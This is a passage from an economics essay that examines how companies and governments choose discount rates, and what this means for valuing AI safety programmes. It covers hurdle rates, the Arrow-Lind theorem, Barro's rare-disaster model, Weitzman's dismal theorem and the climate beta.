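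Surveys also find high hurdles, but differ on how common they are. Barry, Carlin and colleagues report in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that nearly 80 percent of chief financial officers use a hurdle above the cost of capital. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital*, only 38 percent of organisations did. Welch's textbook cites a 2019 survey in which hurdles were typically 4 to 5 percentage points above the cost of capital and rose and fell with it. The conference calls are better evidence on whether hurdles move with the cost of capital, because they show what the same firm did in different years.

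High hurdle rates affect investment. Gormsen and Huber find that when the gap widens by 1 percentage point, the firm's investment rate over the following year is 0.8 percentage points lower. A high rate would also lower the present value of the programme before the board. Its expected benefit of $100 million in year ten is worth $42.2 million today at 9 percent, $32.2 million at 12 percent and $24.7 million at 15 percent.

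Part of the gap arises because many firms leave overheads, such as the cost to headquarters of administering a new project, out of their forecasts and raise the discount rate to compensate. Gormsen and Huber find that the gap is much smaller, but does not disappear, among firms that include all their overheads. A board that applies the higher rate to a safety programme whose budget already includes all its overheads would count them twice.

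A high hurdle rate can also help in negotiations. Franklin explains in *New research shows how firms use hurdle rates differently in practice* that managers can tell a supplier the project will not go ahead unless the price comes down. In the model by Barry and colleagues, the savings can be worth more than the good projects a company loses by insisting on a high return. An AI company might use this tactic when it buys computing power for safety tests, but the tactic would help much less if most of the budget went to its own researchers' salaries.

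### Should a high hurdle offset optimistic forecasts?

People who propose projects tend to overstate the benefits, either because they believe in the work or because they want the funding. Welch's textbook describes high hurdle rates as a natural response. Venture capitalists use hurdle rates as high as 30 percent because they know their average investment will do far worse than projected. One manufacturing executive told CFO (2017), a magazine for finance chiefs, that a large premium was necessary because of "fundamental flaws in the calculations".

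Many of the managers in Gormsen and Huber's data say stable discount rates stop executives from building empires at the shareholders' expense. This defence is especially strong for safety programmes, whose estimated effects are so hard to check. A fixed hurdle rate is also practical because the finance officer can set it once for everybody instead of arguing with each team about how inflated its estimate is.

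Raising the discount rate is a poor correction for exaggerated forecasts because it reduces later benefits more than earlier ones. Suppose every team claims twice the benefit its project will deliver, whenever that benefit arrives. The right correction is to halve the forecast. The table shows what discount rate would have the same effect if the normal rate is 9 percent, and how much a 12 percent hurdle rate would take off.

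| Years until the benefit | Rate that halves its value | Reduction at a 12 percent hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118% | 3% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 30 | 12% | 56% |

A 12 percent hurdle makes the right correction only for benefits about 25 years away.

High hurdle rates may also encourage the exaggeration they are supposed to offset. O'Reilly's *WACC and Hurdle Rates*, an extract from a corporate finance book, warns that they typically lead to more optimistic forecasts. This could easily happen with the safety programme. To pass at 9 percent, the team must claim that spending $50 million will lower the probability of a $10 billion loss by 1.2 percentage points, and at 15 percent it must claim 2.0 points. Nobody could prove either number wrong, so at 15 percent a team that honestly reports 1.2 points is denied money it could have had by claiming 2.0.

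It is better to correct the forecast itself. One finance leader quoted by the Association for Financial Professionals keeps the hurdle rate unchanged and includes the risks of carrying out a project in cash-flow scenarios. The British government did something similar in 2003, when it removed risk from its discount rate and issued separate guidance on correcting optimistic estimates of costs and benefits.

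Such corrections are easiest when an organisation can compare its old forecasts with what happened, which an AI company cannot do for averted catastrophes. Its board can still ask people outside the safety team for their own estimates and work out how effective the programme must be to break even. At the safe rate of 4.94 percent, the programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of the loss by 0.8 percentage points. The directors can then debate whether a reduction of that size is believable, which is more useful than debating whether a 12 percent discount rate feels prudent.

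A higher discount rate does correct one kind of forecasting error. Schnabel (2012) argues that raising the rate can be appropriate when bad events would do lasting damage to a project's cash flows. Suppose a method for controlling AI models has a 3 percent chance each year of becoming permanently useless because models have changed, and the forecast leaves this out. The expected benefit in year ten is 74 percent of the forecast. Because the shortfall compounds each year, as discounting does, an analyst would get the right answer by raising the rate from 9 to 12.4 percent. Multiplying the year-ten forecast by 0.74 gives the same result and makes the assumption visible.

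### The Arrow-Lind theorem

Governments have their own argument for using one rate. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed that a government can sometimes ignore the risk of its projects, because it spreads that risk over so many taxpayers.

Suppose a project will pay $1 billion or nothing, with equal chances, and the government divides the proceeds among 100 million taxpayers. Each will get $10 or nothing. Someone who consumes $50,000 a year and has a γ of 2 would give up about a twentieth of a cent to avoid this uncertainty. All the taxpayers together would give up only about $50,000 of the expected $500 million. If there were twice as many taxpayers, they would give up half as much in total. The project is practically riskless, so the government should discount it at the safe rate.

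Now suppose the economy is equally likely to have a good year, when everyone consumes $52,000, or a bad year, when everyone consumes $48,000. If the project pays only in the good year, taxpayers value its proceeds at about $460 million instead of $500 million. Adding more taxpayers does not reduce this $40 million discount, because although each has a smaller share of the project, there are more of them and they are all poorer in the same year. If the project pays only in the bad year, taxpayers value its proceeds at about $540 million.

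Arrow and Lind's theorem requires a project's returns to be "independent of other components of national income", a condition Gollier (2025) quotes in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*. Many people have nevertheless cited the theorem as a reason to discount all public projects at the safe rate. Gollier objects that most projects pay more when the economy does well, so the safe rate makes too many of them look worthwhile.

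Using one discount rate for every project undervalues those that protect against national misfortune. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The social cost of ignoring risk* (2024) argues that a new hospital should have a discount rate below the interest rate because it is most useful in a health crisis.

Whether the condition holds for AI safety depends partly on the size of the catastrophe. The safe rate is about right for a loss of $10 billion, which is minor next to a large economy, if the risk is unrelated to the state of that economy. The theorem couldn't apply to a catastrophe that halved consumption, because such a loss would change national income itself.

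### How much a single rate costs society

Gollier built a model to estimate what society loses by ignoring differences in risk. In the model, identical people decide every year how much of their wealth to consume and which projects to fund with the rest. Each project has an expected return and a sensitivity to one shock that affects the whole economy. Each can absorb only a limited amount of money, and people can afford about half of the projects available. In 1.7 percent of years the shock is a catastrophe that reduces consumption by about a fifth on average.

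Gollier sets γ at 3 and picks the other inputs so that the model roughly reproduces actual interest rates, economic growth and the extra return on risky assets. The spread of risk among the model's funded projects also resembles that of 49 American industries, whose consumption betas range from 0.02 for healthcare to 2.35 for printing and publishing. People in this economy do best by funding every project whose expected return is above 0.86 percent plus 2.22 percent times its sensitivity to the shock, where the average available project has a sensitivity of 1.

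Gollier then considers a person who ignores this sensitivity and discounts every project at the average rate, 3.08 percent. This person funds about as many projects as everyone else, but too many risky ones and too few safe ones. The average return on the projects rises slightly, from 4.43 to 4.65 percent. The volatility of the person's consumption growth rises from 2.76 to 3.44 percent, which does much more harm than the extra return does good. Overall, the person is as badly off as if they had lost 27 percent of their wealth.

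If everyone uses a single average rate, the loss is equivalent to a permanent 15 percent fall in consumption. If everyone uses the safe rate instead, more projects pass than people can afford, so Gollier assumes that a lottery decides which ones go ahead. If 60 percent of the passing projects go ahead, the loss is equivalent to 45 percent of consumption.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because the 27 percent loss depends heavily on tiny differences in the discount rate. By Gollier's equations, the lone decision maker would lose only 15 percent by using a rate of 3.06 percent instead of 3.08. People in the model reinvest about 97 percent of their wealth each year, so a small change in how much they invest makes a large proportional difference to the little they consume.

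The loss also depends on how much projects differ. If sensitivities to the shock vary twice as much, the lone decision maker loses 50 percent. If expected returns vary twice as much, the loss is 9 percent, since choosing by expected return alone then leads to fewer serious mistakes. Gollier considers both cases unrealistic because they do not match the market data.

The 45 percent figure also depends on the lottery. If 80 percent of the passing projects go ahead instead of 60, the loss falls to 27 percent. Real governments choose among projects by political priority, not at random. The model also applies the single rate to all the capital in the economy, whereas a government's discounting rules cover only its own spending and regulations. The loss from a ministry using one rate is therefore likely to be much smaller than 15 percent of national consumption.

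### What governments do

According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires analysts to adjust the discount rate to each public project's risk. French analysts start from a safe rate of 1.2 percent after inflation and add 2 percent times the project's consumption beta. A project with a beta of −1, whose benefit is 1 percent higher when national consumption is 1 percent lower, gets a rate of −0.8 percent. Gollier reports anecdotes that lobbies for sectors with high betas have repeatedly tried to bring back a single rate.

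Norway used to have a similar system. From 1999 it put projects into three risk classes, with rates of 4, 6 and 8 percent, and recommended separate calculations for large projects. *The social discount rate*, a chapter of a government committee's 2012 report, explained why this had worked badly. Analysts were often unsure which class a project belonged in, and interested parties could choose the assumptions that suited them. Later rules required officials to estimate the risk of the largest projects directly, but they seldom managed to. Many major projects were discounted at the safe rate of 2 percent, with no adjustment for risk, while ordinary smaller ones faced 4 percent.

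The committee recommended 4 percent for nearly all projects for the first 40 years, then 3 percent until year 75 and 2 percent after that. It allowed a lower rate for projects whose risk is obviously low or negative, such as labour market programmes, but did not say how much lower. Its worry about interested parties also applies to AI safety, because a team could exaggerate how closely its programme's benefits coincide with hard times, just as it could exaggerate how well the programme works.

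The Netherlands chose a compromise in 2020, with a standard rate of 2.25 percent. Analysts use 2.9 percent for benefits that depend strongly on how many people use a project and on the state of the economy, and 1.6 percent for fixed costs. The Netherlands has no special rate for benefits that arrive in bad times, so a project that protects against national risk gets the standard rate.

Britain has used a single headline rate since 2003, and that rate is now 3 percent. According to the Norwegian committee, the British rules of 2003 treated the shared risk of most projects as negligible because each project is small compared with national income. But shared risk can matter even for a small project. The project in the example with 100 million taxpayers is tiny compared with the economy, yet it loses 8 percent of its value because it pays in the good year. Freeman and Groom recognised this when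 they recommended a lower rate for projects that pay off mainly in bad times.

The United States has changed its rules more often. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to evaluate regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate was the return on government bonds, and the higher one was the average return on private capital before tax. Gollier cites the economist William Nordhaus, who called the reasoning confused because most of the difference between the two rates is a reward for risk. Because agencies had no rule for choosing between the rates, the first Trump administration could use 7 percent to value the damage from carbon emissions, which made that damage look much smaller.

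The 2023 rules came closer to the theory. They set a rate of 2 percent for certainty equivalents and a default of 3.1 percent for other public spending. Gollier thought the default would still be very costly. He also warned that certainty equivalents would be wrong if analysts assumed that economic risks follow a bell curve, because a bell curve leaves out rare disasters.

Those rules lasted until 2025, when the starting rate for public spending went back to 7 percent and Executive Order 14192, issued that January, instructed the Office to bring back the 2003 rules for regulations.

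The table compares how these rules would value a project that protects against national risk. The project has a consumption beta of −1 and an expected benefit of $100 million (in today's prices) in ten years.

| Rule | Rate after inflation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| France | −0.8% | $108 million |
| Netherlands | 2.25% | $80 million |
| Britain, since November 2026 | 3% | $74 million |
| United States, 2023 default | 3.1% | $74 million |
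| Britain, 2003 to 2026 | 3.5% | $71 million |
| Norway, 2012 proposal for ordinary projects | 4% | $68 million |
| United States, public spending since 2025 | 7% | $51 million |

The French rule is the only one in the table that values the project more highly because it pays off in bad times. But its rate is negative, and negative rates overstate benefits in the distant future. It would value this project's benefit at $223 million if the benefit came after a hundred years. Over ten years, the project passes at every rate in the table except the American 7 percent if it costs $60 million, but only at the French rate if it costs $90 million.

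## Discount rates in economies exposed to rare disasters

Most discount rates that companies and governments use depend on the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds. Economists have long struggled to explain why this premium is so large. One explanation is that shareholders want compensation for the risk of rare disasters, which are sudden, large falls in national output such as those in a world war or a depression. If so, market discount rates already reflect the risk of some catastrophes.

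### Why ordinary fluctuations cannot explain the equity premium

If consumption growth follows a bell curve, the standard model predicts an equity premium of γ × σ², where γ is relative risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. Weitzman (2012), in *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, sets γ at 2.5 and σ at 4 percent. The predicted premium is then 2.5 × 0.04² = 0.4 percentage points, but the premium in American data is about 6 points. The model also predicts a safe rate of 4.8 percent, but the actual rate has been about 1 percent.

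The economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to this puzzle in 1985. Their model could explain a premium of at most 0.39 percentage points. In that model, consumption growth is always somewhat above or below average and never collapses.

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, adds a small chance of a crash to the model. If output has a 0.1 percent chance each year of falling to half its normal level and γ is 6.7, the model gives an equity premium of 6.1 percentage points and a safe rate of 0.7 percent, close to the American figures. If the chance is 0.4 percent, a γ of about 5 is enough. Shares have to offer a high return because they lose most of their value just when their owners are poorest. In a century without a crash, that return looks too high because the risk it compensated for did not materialise.

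Milder crashes explain the equity premium less well. If output falls by only a quarter, the model needs a crash probability of at least 0.8 percent a year and a γ above 8. Mehra and Prescott replied in an article with the same main title as Rietz's, *The equity risk premium* (1988), that they did not consider his model a solution to the puzzle. Many economists shared their doubts. Robert Barro thinks this was mainly because they believed Rietz had assumed disasters more frequent and more severe than any in the historical record.

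### Barro's count of disasters

In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) found 60 episodes across 35 countries over a hundred years in which output per person fell by 15 percent or more. A country therefore had a 1.7 percent chance of entering one in any given year. The average fall was 29 percent. Output per person fell by 31 percent in the United States during the Great Depression and by 64 percent in Germany at the end of the Second World War. Most of the episodes occurred during the two world wars and the Depression, but eleven occurred in Latin America and Asia after 1945.

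*Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates* (Barro 2013) uses a larger dataset that covers 40 countries, some of them from 1870. It also includes smaller disasters, starting at a fall of 10 percent, and contains 185 disasters in total. The yearly probability of a disaster is 4 percent, and the average fall is 21 percent.

Barro's formula for the equity premium is

equity premium = γσ² + p × [E(1 − b)^(−γ) − E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − E(b)].

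The first term, γσ², is the reward for bearing the risk of ordinary fluctuations. In the second term, p is the yearly probability of a disaster, b is the share of output that the disaster destroys, and E is the average over disasters of different sizes. The quantity (1 − b)^(−γ) is the value of an extra dollar after the disaster divided by its value just before.

Rearranging the bracket gives the average of b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]. In a disaster, a shareholder loses a share b of the investment. This loss hurts more than it would in normal times because each dollar is more valuable. The bracket measures this additional harm, and multiplying it by p gives the extra yearly return that shareholders require.

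The additional harm grows very quickly with disaster size. The table uses Barro's γ of 3.3 and assumes that every disaster is the same size and has a 1 percent yearly probability.

| Fall in output | Value of an extra dollar afterwards | Addition to the equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.04 points |
| 21% | 2.2 | 0.25 points |
| 40% | 5.4 | 1.8 points |
| 60% | 20.6 | 11.7 points |

A fall of 60 percent adds nearly fifty times as much to the premium as one of 21 percent, so the explanation relies on the few worst episodes in the data. The bracket averages about 1.19 across all the disasters Barro counts. With σ at 2 percent, ordinary fluctuations account for 0.13 points of the premium and disasters for 4 × 1.19, or nearly 4.8 points. The total matches the 4.9 points that he estimates from historical returns once he removes the extra risk that shareholders bear when companies borrow.

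Barro chose a γ of 3.3 to produce the match, so the match is not independent evidence. The calculation does show that disasters could explain the premium without extreme risk aversion. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011), a survey of this research, reaches the same conclusion.

The formula also treats every disaster as sudden and permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) studies 24 countries and finds that about half of the fall in consumption is later reversed. Allowing for recoveries still gives a sizeable premium, but a substantially smaller one than in simpler models.

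If Barro is broadly right, most of the gap between a company's cost of equity and the safe rate compensates shareholders for the risk of economic collapse, such as from a war or depression. A finance officer who adds a few points to the discount rate because "something terrible could happen to the economy" would then be counting that risk twice. The discount rate for a project that would keep its value through a depression should not include compensation for that risk at all.

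The historical premium reflects the kinds of disaster that investors had experienced or feared, and none of the 185 disasters in Barro's data involved AI. His formula implies that a new danger with a 1 percent yearly probability and the same range of severities would add about 1.2 percentage points to the premium if investors recognised it.

### Spending that makes a disaster less likely

The 2013 paper then asks how much a society should spend on preventing disasters. Barro has environmental disasters in mind, but nothing in the mathematics depends on their cause. The total yearly probability of disaster is π + q, where q is the part that prevention can reduce and π covers everything else. If a society spends a share τ of its output on prevention, then

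q(τ) = q(0) × e^(−λτ).

q(0) is the probability without any spending, and λ measures how effective the spending is. With a λ of 10, spending 1 percent of output lowers the probability by about a tenth, from 1 percent a year to 0.9 percent. Each additional 1 percent of output lowers the remaining probability by about another tenth, so no amount of spending reduces it to zero.

The government chooses τ to make people as well off as possible. If any spending is worthwhile, the best τ satisfies

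r − g = λ × q × (1 − τ) × [E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1] ÷ (γ − 1),

where r is the expected return on shares and g is the expected growth of output. The left side is the return that prevention must earn, and the right side is what a little more of it does earn.

With Barro's numbers, the expected return on shares is 5.9 percent and expected growth is 1.7 percent, so the left side is 4.2 percent. An average disaster permanently reduces output by 21 percent. People would value averting it at 48 percent of a normal year's output for every year of the loss. This is more than the 21 percent lost, for the same reason that the risk multiplier in the halving example was above 1. Because the benefit continues indefinitely and grows with the economy, its present value is 48 percent divided by 4.2 percent, or about 11.5 years of output.

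If q(0) is 1 percent, λ is 8.6 and the government spends 1 percent of output for one year, the probability of disaster that year falls by about 0.086 percentage points. Multiplied by 11.5 years of output, that reduction is worth about 1 percent of output, the same as its cost. The government should therefore spend on prevention only if λ is above about 8.6. The table gives the best level of spending for higher values of λ.

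| Effectiveness (λ) | Best share of output to spend | Remaining yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.87% |
| 15 | 3.6% | 0.58% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 0.43% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.08% |

The best share to spend on prevention rises at first and then falls, because very effective prevention soon leaves little danger to remove. The value of being able to spend on prevention keeps rising. At a λ of 20, people would give up 2.4 percent of their output to be able to spend the best amount on prevention forever, and at a λ of 100, 8 percent.

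These are large budgets for an economy that discounts at the return on stocks. Barro uses that return because prevention preserves a fraction of future output, and other disasters could still destroy part of what it preserves. Prevention can still be worthwhile at this high rate because its payoff already accounts for the severity of the disaster and people's aversion to it.

The model provides no way to estimate λ or q(0). Barro writes that he cannot judge whether a λ of 10 is roughly right, far too big or far too small. The absence of environmental disasters from the record is only weak evidence about q(0). A global disaster would hit many countries at once, so it may be better to treat the record as a single history of 142 years than as 5,349 independent yearly observations. If the probability of disaster were 1 percent a year, there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing none in 142 years.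 If the yearly observations were independent, even a probability of 0.1 percent a year would leave only a 0.5 percent chance of seeing none. The record is even less informative about AI, since advanced models have existed for only a small part of it.

The model also assumes that each year's spending lowers the probability of disaster in that year only. But a method for controlling AI models might remain useful for a decade, in which case a year's AI safety research could be worth paying for at a λ well below 8.6.

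### When lower market returns justify less prevention

Barro shows that whether people should spend more on prevention when market returns are low depends on why returns are low. Low returns seem to favor prevention because they make future benefits worth more today. The table gives three possible reasons for low returns, with λ at 20 and q(0) at 1 percent.

| What changes | Required return, minus growth | Best share of output to spend |
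|---|---|---|
| Impatience falls from 4.4 to 3 percent a year | 4.2% → 2.7% | 4.2% → 6.3% |
| Risk aversion (γ) falls from 5 to 3.3 | 5.5% → 4.2% | 7.2% → 4.2% |
| Disasters become 9 percent smaller | 4.6% → 4.2% | 5.4% → 4.2% |

More patient people care more about the future, so they require a lower return, and they mind disasters just as much, so they spend more on prevention. Lower risk aversion also reduces the required return, but it makes people mind disasters less. The benefit of prevention then falls by more than the required return does, so the best level of spending falls. Milder disasters have the same effect.

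A few other changes, such as faster underlying growth and a fall in the probability of unrelated disasters, work in the same way as patience. If π is 3 percent a year instead of 4, the best share rises from 3.9 to 4.2 percent. These changes alter the value of future output without making the preventable disaster any less harmful.

When bond yields or expected share returns fall, whether a ministry should raise its safety budget depends on why they fell. The budget should rise if investors have only become more patient, but fall if they have become less worried about catastrophes and have good reason to be.

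Barro makes a related criticism of the *Stern Review*, a 2007 report for the British government that used a near-zero rate of impatience to argue for strong action on climate change. The report also set γ at 1, which greatly reduces the value of averting a disaster. With a γ of 3.3 and ordinary market returns, Barro's model can justify spending 1 percent of output or more, the level the report proposed, without assuming near-zero impatience.

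The probability of disaster matters more than anything in the table. If q(0) is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the best share at a λ of 20 drops from 4.2 to 0.7 percent, while the required return hardly changes. A government unsure whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 would learn more from narrowing that range than from settling which discount rate to use.

Barro also considers disasters that harm something other than ordinary consumption, such as the natural environment, and that occur independently of wars and depressions. The required return on preventing them would be closer to the safe rate, which favours prevention. But preventing them would not keep people out of poverty, so the benefit would be smaller. He has not worked out this case, but he expects the smaller benefit to outweigh the lower rate.

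### Weitzman's rule for tail-hedged projects

In Barro's model, prevention preserves a fixed share of output, so its benefit shrinks with the economy. The benefits of other projects would partly survive an economic collapse. Weitzman calls a project tail-hedged if its expected payoff stays above zero however low consumption falls. Backups of essential services would be tail-hedged if they still worked after the collapse.

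He divides the expected payoff into two parts. One part rises and falls in proportion to total consumption, so it is as risky as the economy and should earn the return on shares, which he takes to be 7 percent after inflation. The other is unrelated to consumption and needs to earn only the safe rate of 1 percent. If w is the fraction of the expected payoff that moves with consumption, the single rate under the CAPM would be (1 − w) × 1 + w × 7 percent. If the two parts are equal, this rate is 4 percent at every date.

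Weitzman instead discounts each part at its own rate and adds the results. This amounts to averaging the discount factors, which are the present values of one dollar, instead of the rates:

e^(−Rt) = (1 − w) × e^(−0.01t) + w × e^(−0.07t),

where t is the number of years and R is the effective discount rate for the whole payoff. The table applies the rule to an expected $100, half of it in each part.

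| Years | Value of the unrelated half | Value of the half that moves with consumption | Total | Effective rate | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $45.2 | $24.8 | $70.1 | 3.6% | $67.0 |
| 50 | $30.3 | $1.5 | $31.8 | 2.3% | $13.5 |
| 100 | $18.4 | $0.05 | $18.4 | 1.7% | $1.8 |

The effective rate starts at 4 percent and declines because the risky half loses its present value much faster. After a hundred years, almost all the remaining value comes from the half unrelated to consumption, and the project is worth ten times what it would be at a constant 4 percent. Uncertainty about consumption accumulates over time, so a payoff that does not depend on consumption becomes steadily more valuable compared with one that does.

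The rule makes a large difference to climate policy. In 2010 an American government working group used a constant discount rate of 3 percent to estimate that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide did $21 of damage. Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reports that the estimate rises to $183 when the rate starts at 3 percent and declines according to the rule.

For a safety programme that pays off in ten years, the rule matters much less, raising the value of the $100 by only about $3 compared with a constant 4 percent. The choice of w has a larger effect, since the value is $90 if none of the payoff is related to consumption and $50 if all of it moves with consumption. Weitzman doubts that anyone can estimate w for a one-off project. He proposes starting at one half, mainly to prompt discussion, and then trying other values.

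The decline in the discount rate also depends on the assumption that the project's payoff is the sum of the two parts. If the whole payoff shrinks towards zero as consumption does, the project is what Weitzman calls tail-exposed, and in his standard case the right rate is the same at every date. Board members could therefore agree that 4 percent is right for next year and still disagree by a factor of ten about the present value of a benefit a century away.

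Under Weitzman's rule, the effective rate never falls below the safe rate. The rule averages the discount factors for two parts of a payoff, and an average cannot exceed the larger factor. The larger factor corresponds to the safe rate and applies to the part whose average payoff is the same whether people are rich or poor. Weitzman restricts the rule to payoffs that tend to rise with consumption, to show that even these warrant a low rate in the distant future. He notes that the case for a low rate would be almost too easy to make if the payoff were unrelated to consumption or moved against it.

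The risk multiplier applies to payoffs outside that restriction, which arrive when people would otherwise be poor. Extending Weitzman's formula to a payoff that rises when consumption falls has a similar effect. With w at −0.5, the effective rate is −1.0 percent at ten years and 0.6 percent at a hundred. It rises toward the safe rate as the horizon lengthens, as did the rates implied by the multiplier.

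### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that analysts know how likely disasters of each size are. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers what happens when analysts have to estimate those probabilities from limited experience. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem.

In the simplest version, consumption growth follows a bell curve with an unknown spread. People start with a broad range of beliefs about the spread and update them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. However much data they collect, they cannot completely rule out a very large spread, so they average over many possible bell curves. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve near the middle but has fat tails, meaning that probabilities fall much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

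Weitzman then calculates the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, which is the average of the stochastic discount factor over all futures. Each possible level of consumption contributes its probability multiplied by the value of an extra unit at that level. The total is finite with a bell curve of known spread but infinite with Student's t, because its probabilities fall too slowly.

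To see why, suppose γ is 2 and the distribution estimated from the data is a Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, roughly what thirty observations would give. If consumption falls to 10⁻²⁰ of today's level rather than 10⁻¹⁰, the probability density is about 2 billion times lower, but an extra unit of consumption is worth 10²⁰ times as much. The value weighted by probability density is therefore about 50 billion times higher. More data make the probabilities fall faster as outcomes get worse, but with any finite amount of data, the value of an extra unit eventually grows faster still.

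No one could survive on a ten-billionth of today's consumption, so the calculation needs a floor. Weitzman sets it at the level below which people die, which he derives from the value of a statistical life. This is the total that many people together would pay for small risk reductions that prevent one expected death. If it is 100 times a person's yearly consumption and γ is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. He thinks a higher value may be appropriate for the end of civilisation, and at 1,000 times yearly consumption the floor is 0.1 percent. The general theorem is that the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption grows without limit as the assumed value of a statistical life does.

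The floor makes every answer finite, but the answers depend heavily on its level. Weitzman considers a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the value of life is 1,000 times yearly consumption, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the danger. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33 percent. Neither figure includes discounting for time, so he argues that the debate about discount rates may matter less than the debate about the worst outcomes.

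Nordhaus, known for his models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. He describes two such conditions in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). The tail of the probability distribution has to be fat enough, and the value people place on an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected value can be finite.

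Weitzman accepts that the infinity is easy to remove, but he objects that removing it requires a cut-off, and that nobody has good grounds for choosing one cut-off over another when the result depends on it. This is a strong objection to any single estimate of the value of preventing extinction. It has much less force for a loss with a natural limit, such as the $10 billion loss that the programme before the board would make less likely.

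Market prices are also hard to reconcile with the extreme version of the theorem. If investors believed in a Student's t distribution with no floor, the predicted safe rate would be minus infinity and the predicted equity premium would be infinite. Weitzman's 2012 paper avoids this by assuming tails fatter than a bell curve's but thinner than those of Student's t, chosen to give a safe rate of 1 percent and a return on shares of 7 percent. The evidence from prices is limited, though, because a government bond would probably pay nothing in the worst futures, so we cannot infer from its yield how likely investors think those futures are.

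Another possible reply is that people can wait, learn how bad the danger is and change course. Weitzman answers that greenhouse gases keep warming the planet for centuries after they are emitted, so a correction could come too late. For AI, the reply is convincing only if clear warnings would come while developers could still act on them.

Weitzman notes that the theorem does not require society to spend everything on prevention, and that remedies such as nuclear power or deliberate cooling of the climate may have fat tails of their own. Without a floor, the theorem cannot be used to compare safety programmes. If a programme halves the probability of catastrophe, the expected loss is still infinite, so the averted loss is one infinity minus another, which is undefined.

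Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes that might deserve this kind of analysis, although in 2009 his intuition was that none was nearly as critical as climate change. He recommends that researchers put more effort into finding out how fat the tail is and how to thin it quickly, and less into refining estimates of the most likely outcomes. Someone valuing a programme to prevent human extinction could follow this advice by calculating its value at several floors and reporting how much the results differ.

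## Whether safety work pays off in rich futures or poor ones

AI safety work may have a positive beta if catastrophes threaten mainly in futures where AI has already made people rich, because it would then protect people who are well off by today's standards. Nobody knows how rich people will be in ten or thirty years, especially if AI speeds up economic growth. People who compare safety work to insurance usually conclude that its beta is negative, because it pays off when things go badly. The halving example, in which people would pay 2.6 times the expected loss, fits that view, but it assumed consumption of 100 in every future without a catastrophe, so the futures in which prevention mattered had to be the poor ones.

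Economists have argued about the same question for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, where they have models detailed enough to estimate an answer.

### The climate beta

The climate beta, which is the consumption beta of cutting emissions, is the percentage by which the benefit of a cut rises when total consumption is 1 percent higher. It could plausibly be negative or positive. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide, warming makes people poorer and each avoided ton more valuable, so beta is negative. If technology improves quickly, people become richer and emit more, and the extra warming damages a larger economy, so beta is positive.

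Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, start with a simple model in which damage is proportional to income and rises faster than warming. If damage rises with the square of warming and costs 5 percent of output, uncertainty about growth alone gives a beta of about 2.2, while uncertainty about the climate alone gives a beta of about −19. The second beta is so large in magnitude because a more sensitive climate lowers consumption by only a few percent but greatly increases the benefit of cutting emissions.

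When growth and the climate are both uncertain, the overall beta is roughly an average of the two betas, weighted by how much of the variation in consumption each uncertainty causes. With a beta of 2.2 for growth and −19 for the climate, the average is negative if the climate causes more than about a tenth of the variation.

To estimate the overall beta, Dietz and colleagues used a version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They treated ten inputs as uncertain, including productivity, population, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the damage from warming. They then simulated 50,000 futures, removed one billion tons of carbon dioxide from 2015 emissions in each, and compared the gain in consumption with the level of consumption. The table gives the betas that result if governments do little about emissions.

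| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2115 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Productivity shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

For about a century the beta is close to 1, because productivity shocks outweigh everything else. Cutting emissions therefore adds to the risk that future generations bear, even though the simulations include a small chance of extreme warming and very steep damage. The climate affects the beta more later, when warming has built up. If governments cut emissions deeply, less warming builds up and the beta stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout.

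The estimate assumes that a given amount of warming does more damage, in dollars, to a richer economy. If the damage were the same however rich people are, the beta from uncertain growth would fall by 1 in the simple model. Dietz and colleagues found only one study that measured how damage changes with income, and they call the evidence very thin.

The climate beta also depends on the source of growth. In *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition*, Zhou and van der Ploeg (2023) divide the economy into a clean sector and a carbon-intensive one. If customers can easily switch between the two, good news for the clean sector makes people richer and lowers emissions. The climate beta can then turn negative midway through the transition and become positive again once the clean sector dominates.

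### A higher beta with a higher value

When an investment's beta is near 1, its discount rate is the safe rate plus the full extra return for bearing the economy's risk. Dietz and colleagues put this extra return at about 5 percentage points in American market data, but at only 0.2 points in their model with a γ of 2. They lean towards the market figure.

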